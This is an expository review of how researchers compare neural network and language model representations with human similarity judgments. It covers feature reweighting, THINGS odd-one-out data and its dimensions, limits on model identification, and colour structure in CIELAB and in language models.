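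Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, raise this objection to negative weights. They also raise a more basic objection, that giving each feature its own weight can have different effects on two networks that classify identically. Rotating all the vectors in the last hidden layer, and the final layer's weights to match, leaves a classifier's output unchanged, much as in Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's example with four units. But the rotation changes what each feature measures.

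Attarian and colleagues compared several kinds of weighting on 112,784 human judgments about bird photographs, each recording which of two birds was more like a third. VGG's raw similarities predicted 67.8 percent of these judgments, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The method of Peterson and colleagues predicted 78.0 percent, even with its penalty tuned in its favour. Using a full matrix of weights instead of a diagonal W raised the best result to 90.3 percent.

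A full matrix can have more than 16 million weights, about 185 for every judgment used in fitting. Accuracy fell on photographs not used in fitting, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The fit improved when one bird's similarity to another could differ from the second bird's similarity to the first. People judge this way, and might find North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea, but a symmetric similarity matrix cannot represent this difference.

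The network was the same throughout, so the rise from 67.8 to 90.3 percent reflects greater freedom in the fitting. More freedom can also make it harder to choose between networks. In simulations of brain data, *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) found that learned weights often improved the fit of both the model that had generated the data and its rival.

### Fewer dimensions

In *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023) asked how many dimensions are needed to predict the ratings. They used the same six sets of ratings but compressed VGG's 4,096 features into a few new dimensions, each a weighted mixture of all the features, and chose the mixtures that best predicted the ratings.

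Six dimensions were enough to reach about 0.60 on the animals, slightly above the raw score for all 4,096 features. With 64 dimensions the score was 0.64, compared with 0.74 for one weight per feature under the stricter control. Some sets improved only slightly over the raw score, such as fruits, which rose from 0.27 to 0.30.

The new dimensions are easier to interpret than thousands of weights. The main one for animals ran from non-mammals to mammals, and another separated birds from the rest. With only two dimensions, the animals divided into primates and everything else. A biologist would recognise these distinctions, but Jha and colleagues found them by fitting human ratings. The results show that people use such distinctions and that VGG's features can express them, but not that VGG weights them as heavily as people do.

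The small number of dimensions may also reflect VGG more than people. When Jha and colleagues replaced the human ratings with VGG's own cosine similarities, 10 to 20 dimensions were again enough, even for sets of up to 1,920 images. VGG's features therefore seem highly redundant whatever the target.

Dimensions fitted to one set again did poorly on the others. The fruit and vegetable sets had the most in common, followed by the animal and vehicle sets. Jha and colleagues suspect that animals and vehicles overlap because their photographs have similar backgrounds, such as grass, sky and water. If so, part of the match on these sets may come from the backgrounds.

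### Sketches and meaningless shapes

A network can also match people's similarity judgments on a set of images mainly because it separates a few obvious categories. Mukherjee and Rogers (2024), in *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, tested this with 128 sketches of birds, dogs, cars and chairs. They asked 85 people which of two sketches was more like a third, and used the answers to place the sketches on a two-dimensional map. They then tried to predict each sketch's position from the features of five networks, compressed to three dimensions.

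The best network was CLIP-ViT, which was trained to match images with captions. Its predictions accounted for 84 percent of the variance in distances on the human map. A label giving each sketch's category, out of four, accounted for 91 percent. Once the regression included categories, parts and basic image measurements, no network added more than 1 percent.

This agrees with *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, which found that people's similarity judgments reflect categories beyond what visual features explain. But people also judged some sketches of the same category as more alike than others, which category labels cannot explain. The labels give no basis for a choice in more than 62 percent of the possible triplets.

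In a second experiment, Mukherjee and Rogers used 64 line drawings of abstract shapes that people could not recognise as objects. The networks now added 11 to 29 percent to the variance explained by simpler measurements, such as overall shape and overlap. With no familiar categories involved, the networks evidently captured something about perceived shape that the simpler measurements missed.

In both experiments, no network on its own predicted people's choices as well as people agreed with one another, but all five did when combined with the simpler measurements in a fitted regression. Fitting also changed which network best matched people's choices. On the abstract shapes, CLIP-ViT predicted those choices best of the five after compression and regression, but worst when Mukherjee and Rogers used its raw distances directly.

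## Odd-one-out choices among 1,854 objects

Peterson and colleagues used sets of 120 photographs, and most sets showed only one kind of thing. Covering everyday objects in general takes many more items, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. The THINGS database contains photographs of 1,854 objects with ordinary English names. These make 1,717,731 pairs, so rating each pair ten times would take more than 17 million ratings.

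In 2020 Martin Hebart and colleagues showed people photographs of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. A person who picks the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra has in effect judged the cat and the dog to be the most similar pair, without having to rate their similarity on a scale. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) reports that 5,301 online workers made 1.46 million such choices.

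The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the choices cover less than 0.2 percent of them. People also disagree about many triplets. Given a knife, a table and a candelabra, one person might pair the knife with the table because both belong to a meal, and another might pair it with the candelabra because both are metal. To measure this disagreement, Hebart and colleagues had 25 people answer each of 1,000 triplets. They estimated the reliability ceiling, the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting the choices, at 67.22 percent. Guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

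### From choices to dimensions

Hebart and colleagues then looked for a small set of dimensions that could explain the choices. In their model, each object has one number per dimension. A dog might have a high number on a dimension for animals, and a spoon a zero. The similarity *s*<sub>ab</sub> of objects *a* and *b* is the sum of the products of their numbers, dimension by dimension. For a triplet *a*, *b*, *c*, the probability that a person picks *c* as the odd one out is

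P(*c*) = exp(*s*<sub>ab</sub>) / (exp(*s*<sub>ab</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>ac</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>bc</sub>))

A computer starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the observed choices are as probable as possible. Nobody specifies what the dimensions should mean, but no number can be negative, and a penalty pushes as many numbers as possible to zero. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, explain that the ban on negative numbers stops dimensions from cancelling each other out, and that the penalty reflects the observation that a few properties are usually enough to characterise an object. Both restrictions also make the dimensions easier to interpret, so people can name them partly because of the method.

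The 1.46 million choices yielded 49 dimensions, which people named by looking at the objects that scored highest on each. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists most of a similar set of 66, including food-related, animal-related, metallic or artificial, red, tubular, valuable or precious, and stereotypically feminine. An instrument could measure whether an object is red or tubular, but whether it is precious or stereotypically feminine depends on how people treat it, so a network that captured those last two dimensions would have captured something about people.

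The number of dimensions depends on the data and the fitting method, so 49 is not a fixed count of the ways people compare objects. *VICE* (2022) introduced a later method, which gave 45 dimensions in the study by Muttenthaler and colleagues. Mahner and colleagues applied the same method to an enlarged set of 4.7 million choices, described in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, and found 68. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that VICE predicted 64 percent of people's choices, close to the ceiling of 67.22 percent, although it works only for images in the fitting data.

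### How the third object changes the comparison

A small invented example shows how the model handles a triplet. Suppose there are only three dimensions:

| | Animal | Transport | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse-drawn cart | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Canoe | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Spoon | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The dog and the cart have a similarity of 2×1 = 2, the cart and the canoe 1.5×1.5 = 2.25, and the dog and the canoe 0. For this triplet, the model predicts that 53 percent of people will pick the dog as the odd one out, 41 percent the canoe and 6 percent the cart. If a spoon replaces the canoe, the model predicts that 79 percent will pick the spoon.

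The dog and the cart have the same numbers in both triplets, but people pair them 41 percent of the time when the third object is the canoe and 79 percent when it is the spoon. The canoe draws attention to the cart as a means of transport, while with the spoon, the horse is the only link between any two of the objects. Researchers get one similarity value for the dog and the cart by averaging over all possible third objects. If the canoe and the spoon were the only third objects, the value would be 0.60. Each cell in a THINGS similarity matrix is therefore an average over many respects in which two objects can be alike.

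The model can explain this kind of context effect with a fixed similarity for each pair, but it cannot explain why people would answer the same triplet differently in different situations. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give an example with a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model with fixed similarities picked the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. But when the context was a picture of a deer, people chose the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals.

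Born and colleagues trace this point to Amos Tversky, who argued in 1977 that similarity is not a kind of distance, because people's judgments depend on context and are asymmetric, as in the earlier example of North Korea and China. Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features. The similarity of *a* to *b* rises with the features they share and falls with the features that only one of them has:

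*s*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(shared) − α*f*(only *a*) − β*f*(only *b*)

Here *f* measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. If α is larger than β, the features of the thing a person is asking about count more than those of the thing it is compared with. Suppose someone knows six features that North Korea and China share, two that only North Korea has and ten that only China has. With θ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and every feature counting 1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 6 − 5 − 0.2 = 0.8.

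The odd-one-out task cannot reveal asymmetric similarity judgments, because a person who picks the canoe as the odd one out pairs the dog with the cart without judging whether the dog is more like the cart than the cart is like the dog. A similarity matrix built from these choices is therefore symmetric even if people's judgments are not.

Born and colleagues let the context change the weights. They kept the kind of formula that Peterson and colleagues used for reweighting, but added a small network to compute the weights from the context picture. In the invented example, a picture of a deer as context might multiply the animal products by 1.5. The similarity of the dog and the cart would then rise from 2 to 3, and the share of people expected to leave out the canoe would rise from 41 to 66 percent.

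They tested this on another set of judgments, in which people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into six triplets, each made up of the two chosen pictures and one of the rest, with the central picture as the context. The table shows how often the networks' computed choices matched people's:

| Network | Original | Refitted, without context | Refitted, with context |
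|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 0.536 | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| SigLIP, trained on images with text | 0.471 | 0.582 | 0.682 |
| ViT, trained on category labels | 0.386 | 0.460 | 0.539 |
| ViT, already tuned to human judgments | 0.579 | 0.585 | 0.672 |

Context improved the match for every network, even the one already tuned towards human judgments. But the participants in this experiment did not pick an odd one out. Born and colleagues assumed that the two pictures most like the central one are also more like each other than like the third. They acknowledge that the original task does not require this, since a person might choose one picture because it shows a similar animal and another because it shows a similar forest.

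### Which image networks agree with people

Researchers can score an image network on the odd-one-out task by computing the similarity between its activation vectors for each pair of the three images, finding the most similar pair, and treating the remaining image as the network's choice.

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a large collection of networks with people's odd-one-out choices, using cosine similarity. A network's accuracy at sorting photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet was almost unrelated to its agreement with people (*r* = 0.099). The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, made no difference either. Changing only the training goal affected agreement substantially, while changing only the architecture had little effect.

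The training goal mattered even for networks that learned without labels. Some were trained to give similar vectors to two altered versions of one photograph and dissimilar vectors to different photographs, while others were trained only to give the two versions similar vectors. Two networks of the first type, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, agreed with people more than three networks of the second type did, although those three were better at classifying ImageNet photographs.

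Agreement with people also depended on training data, and was highest for networks trained on images paired with text or on JFT-3B, a private collection of labelled photographs. After Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation to human choices, all of these networks predicted 60 to 61.5 percent of choices on new images. The image-text networks had trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but the larger collections gave no clear advantage. The fitted transformations also improved the match with two other sets of judgments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen, so they captured more than peculiarities of the odd-one-out task.

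This ranking may arise because people tend to caption and label photographs with the same categories they use when picking an odd one out. But these training sets were also larger and more varied than ImageNet, so the comparison cannot show whether the human descriptions or the variety of images produced the ranking. The results for networks trained without labels show that human descriptions aren't the only factor.

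The overall scores also hide large differences between kinds of object. Muttenthaler and colleagues took the triplets that VICE predicted correctly and grouped them by the dimension that mattered most for the pair people chose. Networks did well where the deciding dimension was food or animals and badly where it was sport or royalty. The ranking of networks could also change with the dimension. Image-text networks had good overall scores but were among the worst on the vehicle dimension before fitting.

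Mahner and colleagues compared the dimensions underlying people's choices with those underlying a neural network's. They used VGG-16, which is related to the network that matched people best in the study by Peterson and colleagues, and computed its odd one out for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They fitted the same kind of sparse model to both sets of choices and found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

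Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, including ones for food, technology, roundness and greenness. Two experts sorted the dimensions into visual, semantic and mixed. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, meaning that they concerned what an object is or what it is for, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. The same visual bias appeared in four other networks, and also when a text model replaced the experts.

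In a direct comparison, the network's dimensions only approximated the human ones, and the network applied them less consistently. Other tests had seemed to confirm the names people gave the network's dimensions. For example, when Mahner and colleagues generated images to score as high as possible on one dimension, the images had the property that people had named. But people chose each name from a handful of top-scoring images, so a dimension can have a sensible name without sorting the remaining objects as people do.

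### What language models answer and what their activations show

Researchers can get a language model's odd-one-out choice by computing it from the activation vectors for the words, as they do with image networks, or by asking the model. The two methods can give considerably different results, so a claim that a language model "matches people" needs to specify which method was used.

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, for 30 items in all. A three-dimensional map built from their choices predicted 75 percent of the held-out choices, which was also how often people agreed with one another. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) summarises the earlier paper's finding that people's conceptual structure stayed consistent, while language models'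 structure varied with the task. If one model's answers produce different structures on two tasks, neither structure can simply be called the model's representation of the concepts.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments of the 1,854 THINGS objects. The judgments came from people and from two AI models that are now old, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Du and colleagues fitted a 66-dimensional sparse model to each group's choices. The dimensions fitted to the AI models' choices were easy to interpret, and they aligned strongly with the human dimensions and with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories of object.

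These dimensions come from the models' answers, so they are not direct evidence about activations. Ramidi and Scharp also raise two general doubts about such agreements. The method of analysis might create some of the common structure, which is a reasonable worry when the same sparse model is fitted to both sets of choices. The structure might also reflect the conditions under which humans live and produce data, rather than anything more universal.

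Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, scored the same models' answers and activations separately. They used 2,539 word triplets, each with at least 17 human judgments about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and counted how often 32 language models agreed with the majority. The table shows five models that had also gone through instruction tuning (further training on following requests). The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

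| Model | Activations | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Individual people agreed with the majority 82 percent of the time on average, and guessing would give 50 percent. The smallest models answered no better than chance, although their activations matched the majority almost as often as a person does. The four OpenELM models almost never gave a valid answer, yet their activations scored between 0.77 and 0.81.

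The activation scores have an advantage, however, because Linhardt and colleagues computed a choice at every layer and reported the layer that agreed best with people, whereas each model's answers gave a single score. This selection may explain part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.44, but probably not all of it. The activations also barely reflected how divided people were. When a model's two candidate words were almost equally close to the third, people were only slightly more likely to disagree.

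In one triplet, people were asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat". Most chose "meow", but "rat" was closer in the activations of every model without instruction tuning. This counts as an error because the majority choice is the standard. A zoologist comparing the things the words refer to would choose "rat", since cats and rats are both mammals and a meow is a sound.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used only the models' answers, partly because there is no general rule for choosing comparable layers in different models. They asked 77 language models 35,000 questions each about 128 THINGS objects, then compared a map built from each model's answers with the human map. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a close match. Larger models matched people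 better, but size had no separate effect once the analysis accounted for other differences between models. Some openly available models matched people better than GPT-5.4, which is much stronger on standard tests.

Studdiford and colleagues also included FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that occur near it in text. It matched people's choices notably well, although it is far smaller than any of the language models and cannot follow instructions. Much of the structure in people's choices about photographs is therefore already present in patterns of word use. A language model could learn this structure from text without learning anything further about the objects, so a shared source is a plausible explanation for much of the match between language models and people.

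Text also provides only limited information about objects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested the activations of the language model LLaMA3-70B on the THINGS choices, which people had made from photographs. It found signs that the model diverged from people on dimensions that depend on appearance.

### Whether the best-fitting network is the right one

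Researchers often treat the network that best predicts people's choices as the best model of how people represent objects. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this assumption in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using simulations in which they knew the right answer.

Avitan and Golan began with 20 image networks and fitted a full matrix of weights to each, using about 4.5 million human choices from THINGS. Several of the fitted networks came close to the ceiling, and none predicted people's choices significantly better than all the others. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial choices, with enough randomness to make them as variable as people's. Starting again from the original activations of all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the choices, they fitted new weights to the artificial choices. If the method works, the network that generated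 the choices should predict new artificial choices best.

Avitan and Golan repeated this with each network in turn as the source and with 30 random samples of triplets, which gave 600 simulations for each amount of data. Guessing would identify the right network 5 percent of the time.

| Triplets used for fitting | What had to be identified | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand | One of 20 networks | Below 20% |
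| 100,000 | One of 20 networks | Below 50% |
| 4.2 million | One of 20 networks | Below 80% |
| 4.2 million | One of 30 networks | About 70% |
| 4.2 million | The type of training | 73.7% |
| 4.2 million | The type of architecture | 70.3% |

The results in the last two rows are worse than they look, because there were only three types of training (with labels, without labels, and with images and text) and two types of architecture, so guessing would often be right. Even with almost as much data as the whole enlarged THINGS set, the method regularly got these broad distinctions wrong.

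The errors were also systematic. One network, a version of CLIP, was repeatedly misidentified as the source of other networks' choices. For four of the 20 networks, an average of more than one rival predicted the network's choices better than the network itself did.

Avitan and Golan attribute much of the problem to the fitting. They compared each network's similarities with those of VICE, used as a stand-in for human similarities, before and after fitting. Fitting moved every network towards VICE. Networks that started far from it changed the most, and their choices were then easier for other networks to reproduce. A network that already resembles VICE, like the CLIP model, needs only a small adjustment to reproduce choices that follow the human pattern, so it can be the best predictor of those choices even when another network made them.

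After fitting, the best networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested all scored within 1.5 percentage points of one another. Networks with more units have more weights to fit, but giving every network the same number of weights did not make them easier to tell apart. Restricting how much the fitting could change each network did, but the networks then predicted people's choices less well. The scores from before fitting are therefore better evidence about differences between networks.

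In these simulations, the network that produced the choices was always among the candidates. In a real study, the choices come from the human mind, which is not one of the networks, so the success rates are for an easier problem than the one researchers face. The rates also depend on which 20 networks were tested.

### Different features, the same similarities

A high score can be misleading even without fitting. Because of the positions of the objects, the two systems that Dujmović and colleagues simulated matched on birds and bicycles but not on dogs and airplanes.

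Each object in the simulation has a position on a flat map of two features. One system bases similarity on the straight-line distance *d* between two positions, using exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The other uses the cosine, so only the directions of the two positions from the origin matter. Suppose, with invented coordinates, that a typical bird is at (1, 4) and a typical bicycle at (4, 1). The squared distance is 18, so with σ = 3 the first system gives a similarity of 0.37. The second gives 0.47. Two birds close together would score near 1 in both systems. For a set of birds and bicycles, both similarity matrices therefore have high values within each kind and lower values between kinds, so the two matrices correlate strongly.

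If a typical dog is instead at (1, 1) and a typical airplane at (4, 4), the squared distance is again 18, so the first system still gives 0.37. But the two positions lie in the same direction, so the second system gives 1 and cannot distinguish dogs from airplanes.

Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading match a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the choice of objects a "modulation effect". In the birds and bicycles set, distance and direction are confounded (they vary together), so a high score cannot show which one a system uses. Dujmović and colleagues argue that standard image sets are probably confounded too, because they usually contain objects from a hierarchy of categories. Animals differ from vehicles in shape, texture, colour and background, so a system that responded to any one of these could separate them.

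The results for VGG-16 suggest that this happens with real photographs. Its dimensions are more visual than people's, yet it predicts human similarity judgments well. A network could group the animals in THINGS by fur and grass while people group them as animals, and most random triplets would not reveal the difference, because three objects drawn at random from 1,854 are usually very different. Triplets of three animals, where fur and grass help less, are much rarer.

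This may also help explain two results that seem to conflict. The image networks tested by Muttenthaler and colleagues did well on triplets decided by whether an object was an animal or a food. Studdiford and colleagues found that language models matched people less well on animals and foods than on furniture and containers, but they compared objects within each category, which is a different test from separating animals from everything else. The models also differ, so the explanation remains uncertain.

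Avitan and Golan recommend choosing images on which the candidate networks disagree, as Guo and colleagues did with faces. Such images separate confounded features. For example, a photograph of a dog on a kitchen floor would distinguish networks that rely on grass from those that do not.

### Using predicted judgments as the human standard

Even the odd-one-out task becomes expensive with many thousands of images, so researchers have started to predict people's judgments instead of collecting them. They use regression to estimate an image's position on the 49 human dimensions from a network's activations, then calculate similarities from those positions. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that, for most networks, such a regression explained more than 70 percent of the variance in the leading VICE dimensions but did worse on the less important ones.

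For new photographs of mixed objects, the best predictions of this type correlate above 0.8 with human similarities. For sets that contain only one kind of thing, such as furniture or vegetables, the best correlation is about 0.54. The predictions therefore reflect the difference between a chair and a carrot well, but are much less reliable about which two chairs people would find most alike.

Predicted judgments can be useful, for example for choosing which triplets to show people, but they cause problems if they replace human judgments as the target. A researcher who compares a second network with that target is partly comparing two networks. If the predictions come from CLIP, networks trained in the same way will have an advantage, because they are likely to share its mistakes. If CLIP's activations contain little information about a dimension, such as what makes something royal, the target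 will contain little too, and a network that lacks the dimension will score barely any lower.

The reliability ceiling would also lose its meaning. A fitted model gives the same prediction every time, so a network could score close to 1 against it even on triplets where people are evenly split. Born and colleagues note that machine learning researchers already use models in place of human raters because human data is costly. A study that reports agreement with "human similarity" therefore needs to report how many of its judgments came from people.

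## Colour and pitch, where human similarity departs from physics

There is no agreed physical measure of how similar a dog and a horse-drawn cart are, so a network that matches people's choices about them might be capturing something about the world or only about people. These possibilities are easier to distinguish for colour and musical pitch, because physicists can measure light and sound independently of how people perceive them, and people's similarity judgments differ from those measurements in known ways.

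### Hues on a line and hues on a circle

Light of a single wavelength looks violet at about 400 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and red at about 700, with blue, green, yellow and orange in between. Violet and red are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people find violet more like red than like yellow. Purples and magentas fill the gap between violet and red. No single wavelength produces them, and people see them when light from both ends of the spectrum reaches the eye together. Hues arranged by judged similarity therefore form a circle.

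Whether hues lie on a line or a circle has less effect on a similarity matrix than one might expect. If violet, blue, green, yellow, orange and red are equally spaced along a line, violet and red are five steps apart, more than any other pair. If they are equally spaced around a circle, with one more place between red and violet for purple, violet and red are only two steps apart, the same as violet and green. Yet the Spearman correlation between the two sets of 15 distances is 0.88. A network could order hues purely by wavelength and still score well against human hue similarity, because only the three pairs that span most of the spectrum would lower its score. Including purple would distinguish the two structures better, since a wavelength matrix has no row for it.

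### Different lights that look the same

People also see some physically different lights as identical. These lights, called metamers, exist because the eye has only three types of colour receptor, or cone. Each type adds up its response to all the light that reaches it, so the eye reduces a whole spectrum to three totals.

The sensitivities in this example are invented. Cones sensitive to long wavelengths (L) have a response of 0.9 per unit of pure yellow light and 0.5 per unit of green or red light. For cones sensitive to medium wavelengths (M), the values are 0.72 for yellow, 1.0 for green and 0.1 for red. The third type of cone hardly responds to any of these lights.

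| Light | L cones | M cones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units of yellow | 90 | 72 |
| 60 units of green and 120 of red | 30 + 60 = 90 | 60 + 12 = 72 |

Two lights with no wavelength in common look the same if they produce the same total response in each of the eye's three types of cone. Such lights are metamers, and *A neural field model for color perception unifying assimilation and contrast* (2018) defines a colour as a class of lights that are metamers of one another.

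Digital photographs and screens use three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue light, because three are enough for human eyes. A network trained on photographs never receives the full spectrum, so human vision has shaped its input before training starts.

### What CIELAB measures

Most studies of colour in networks use CIELAB as the target structure. The International Commission on Illumination created it, and according to *ABANICCO* (2022) it follows the ideas of the Munsell system, an earlier arrangement of colour samples. CIELAB gives each colour three coordinates: L for lightness, a for its position between green and red, and b for its position between blue and yellow. In the original formula, the difference between two colours is the straight-line distance

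ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

The Commission chose the coordinates so that equal distances would roughly match equal differences in how colours look. Later formulas, such as CIEDE2000, correct the distances where they departed from people's judgments. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) gives 2.3 as the smallest difference that people notice under controlled conditions.

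CIELAB is therefore a human similarity structure. Its coordinates are calculated from measured light, but the formula is based on human vision. Metamers get the same coordinates, although an instrument can easily tell them apart.

Researchers don't always separate physical from perceptual measures of colour. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, describe CIELAB distance as perceptual in some places but call it "physical color geometry" in another. Because CIELAB is fitted to human vision, a network that matches it has been shown to resemble people rather than to have captured something about light.

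### Colour words in text-trained models

In the best-known study of this kind, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. They call CIELAB a perceptual space, but also give perceptual structure as an example of structure "grounded in world".

The colours came from an earlier survey in which 51 people named each of the 330 chips on a Munsell chart with any single word they liked. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common of the resulting 122 terms and placed each at the average CIELAB position of the chips people had given that name. The target therefore depends on people through both the names and CIELAB.

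Abdou and colleagues assumed that beyond some distance two colours simply look different, so they converted each distance *d* into a similarity, exp(−0.001*d*²). The similarity is 0.90 at a distance of 10, 0.41 at 30 and 0.03 at 60.

To get a vector for each colour word, they put the word into 366 short sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the activations. They also tried sentences from the web and the word on its own. They compared the similarities between the models' colour vectors with those in CIELAB, using Kendall's correlation.

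With sentences as context, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA had Kendall correlations with CIELAB of between 0.23 and 0.26. Without context, scores varied widely between layers, and the highest was 0.33, from RoBERTa. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.25 means that the model and CIELAB agree on which of two colour pairs is more alike 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The match is weak but real, since no correlation was significant when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours' CIELAB positions.

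Simple word statistics were enough to produce part of the match. Vectors that recorded only which words occur near each colour term scored 0.11 to 0.17. FastText, the older word-vector method that also did well on the THINGS choices, scored 0.23, the same as ELECTRA's best layer with the controlled sentences. The match was also closer for broad groups of colours than for fine distinctions. In both BERT and CIELAB, violet was close to purple, lavender, pink and orange, but the order within such groups did not match consistently.

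#### The higher score from a fitted map

Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from word vectors to CIELAB coordinates, which is a form of reweighting. For each chip, they averaged the vectors of the words people had used for it, weighted by popularity, and predicted the chip's coordinates from that average. The models' best layers explained about 0.75 of the variance, after subtracting the score from a control with randomly swapped coordinates.

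This score is less impressive than it looks. The 330 chips share only 18 words, and each vector has about a thousand numbers, so a linear map can send each word to almost any point in a three-dimensional space. The task then amounts to estimating a chip's colour from the share of people who called it green, blue or turquoise, which should work even if the words are represented by random vectors.

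The baseline results are consistent with this explanation. The baselines' Kendall correlations were mostly lower than those of the language models, but their map scores were nearly as high, at 0.70 to 0.72. The control does not rule out this explanation, because swapping the chips' coordinates breaks the link between names and colours but leaves the vectors unchanged. A stricter test would hold out whole words, so that the map had to place turquoise, for example, without having been fitted to any chip called turquoise.

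#### How people use colour words

Abdou and colleagues also examined why some words matched CIELAB better than others. Words for warm colours such as red and yellow generally matched it better than words for cool ones. Earlier research had found that, across languages, people communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones, perhaps because objects that matter to people tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool.

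Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched less well. Words that often modify nouns directly, and modify many different nouns, matched better. How often a word appeared in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no difference, although such statements might seem to teach colours most directly. The match therefore depends partly on how people write about colours.

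#### Newer language models

Loyola and colleagues repeated the comparison with six newer models, one of which also takes images. They used more than 8,500 colour descriptions in ten languages and about 21,000 others that were more inventive, such as "garden's darkest night". Their measure, centred kernel alignment, compares two similarity matrices after subtracting the average similarities. Its values run from 0 to 1 and are not comparable with Kendall correlations.

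| Model | Best layer | Final layer | Best layer, with a basic colour word | Best layer, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The first two columns of scores come from repeated samples of 122 English descriptions. The last two come from the full English set, split by whether a description contains a basic colour word such as "red".

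In these small samples, the best layer for Llama, Mistral and Qwen was layer 0, which holds only the stored vectors for pieces of words. There, "dark green" and "light green" are similar because both contain "green". Shared words may explain much of the match, and why descriptions with basic colour words scored three to four times higher. The low scores without such words are partly due to the descriptions, since a person who read only "shark skin" could not recover the exact shade either.

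Activations can contain information about colour even when the match in similarity is weak. A simple classifier trained on Mistral's activations at layer 6 distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 percent accuracy. The matrices for different languages also resembled one another, with average scores of 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the final layer.

Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a partly shared pattern in how different languages describe colour, rather than the structure of colour perception. But speakers of different languages have similar eyes, so some of the shared pattern may come from perception.

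### Colours that occur together in photographs

All of these models learned from words. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues looked for a similar structure in images as part of their argument that different networks converge on a common representation of reality.

They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each pair of colours A and B they then calculated the pointwise mutual information,

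PMI(A, B) = log( *p*(A, B) / (*p*(A) *p*(B)) )

which measures how much more often two colours occur together than chance would predict. Suppose that two shades of blue each fill 10 percent of all pixels. By chance, 1 percent of neighbouring pairs would combine them. If 4 percent do, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. If a blue and an equally common orange make up only 0.25 percent of pairs, their PMI is −1.39.

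Huh and colleagues treated colours with a high PMI as similar and used multidimensional scaling to place them in three dimensions. They then rotated, rescaled and, where necessary, flipped the result to fit CIELAB. They did the same with 20 colour words, using vectors from two language models. They avoided Abdou and colleagues' linear map because it distorts distances and easily overfits so few words. In the plots, the layouts from pixels, words and CIELAB look roughly alike.

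Nobody judged similarity to produce the pixel statistics, so this match is better evidence about the world than a match with human ratings. Neighbouring parts of a surface usually differ only slightly in shade, which would make similar colours occur together, and human colour vision may have adapted to such regularities. But human choices affect the images, because people decided what to photograph and cameras recorded three channels suited to human eyes. The layouts were also rotated to fit CIELAB, which is itself based on human colour perception. They were compared by eye, which doesn't measure how closely they agree.

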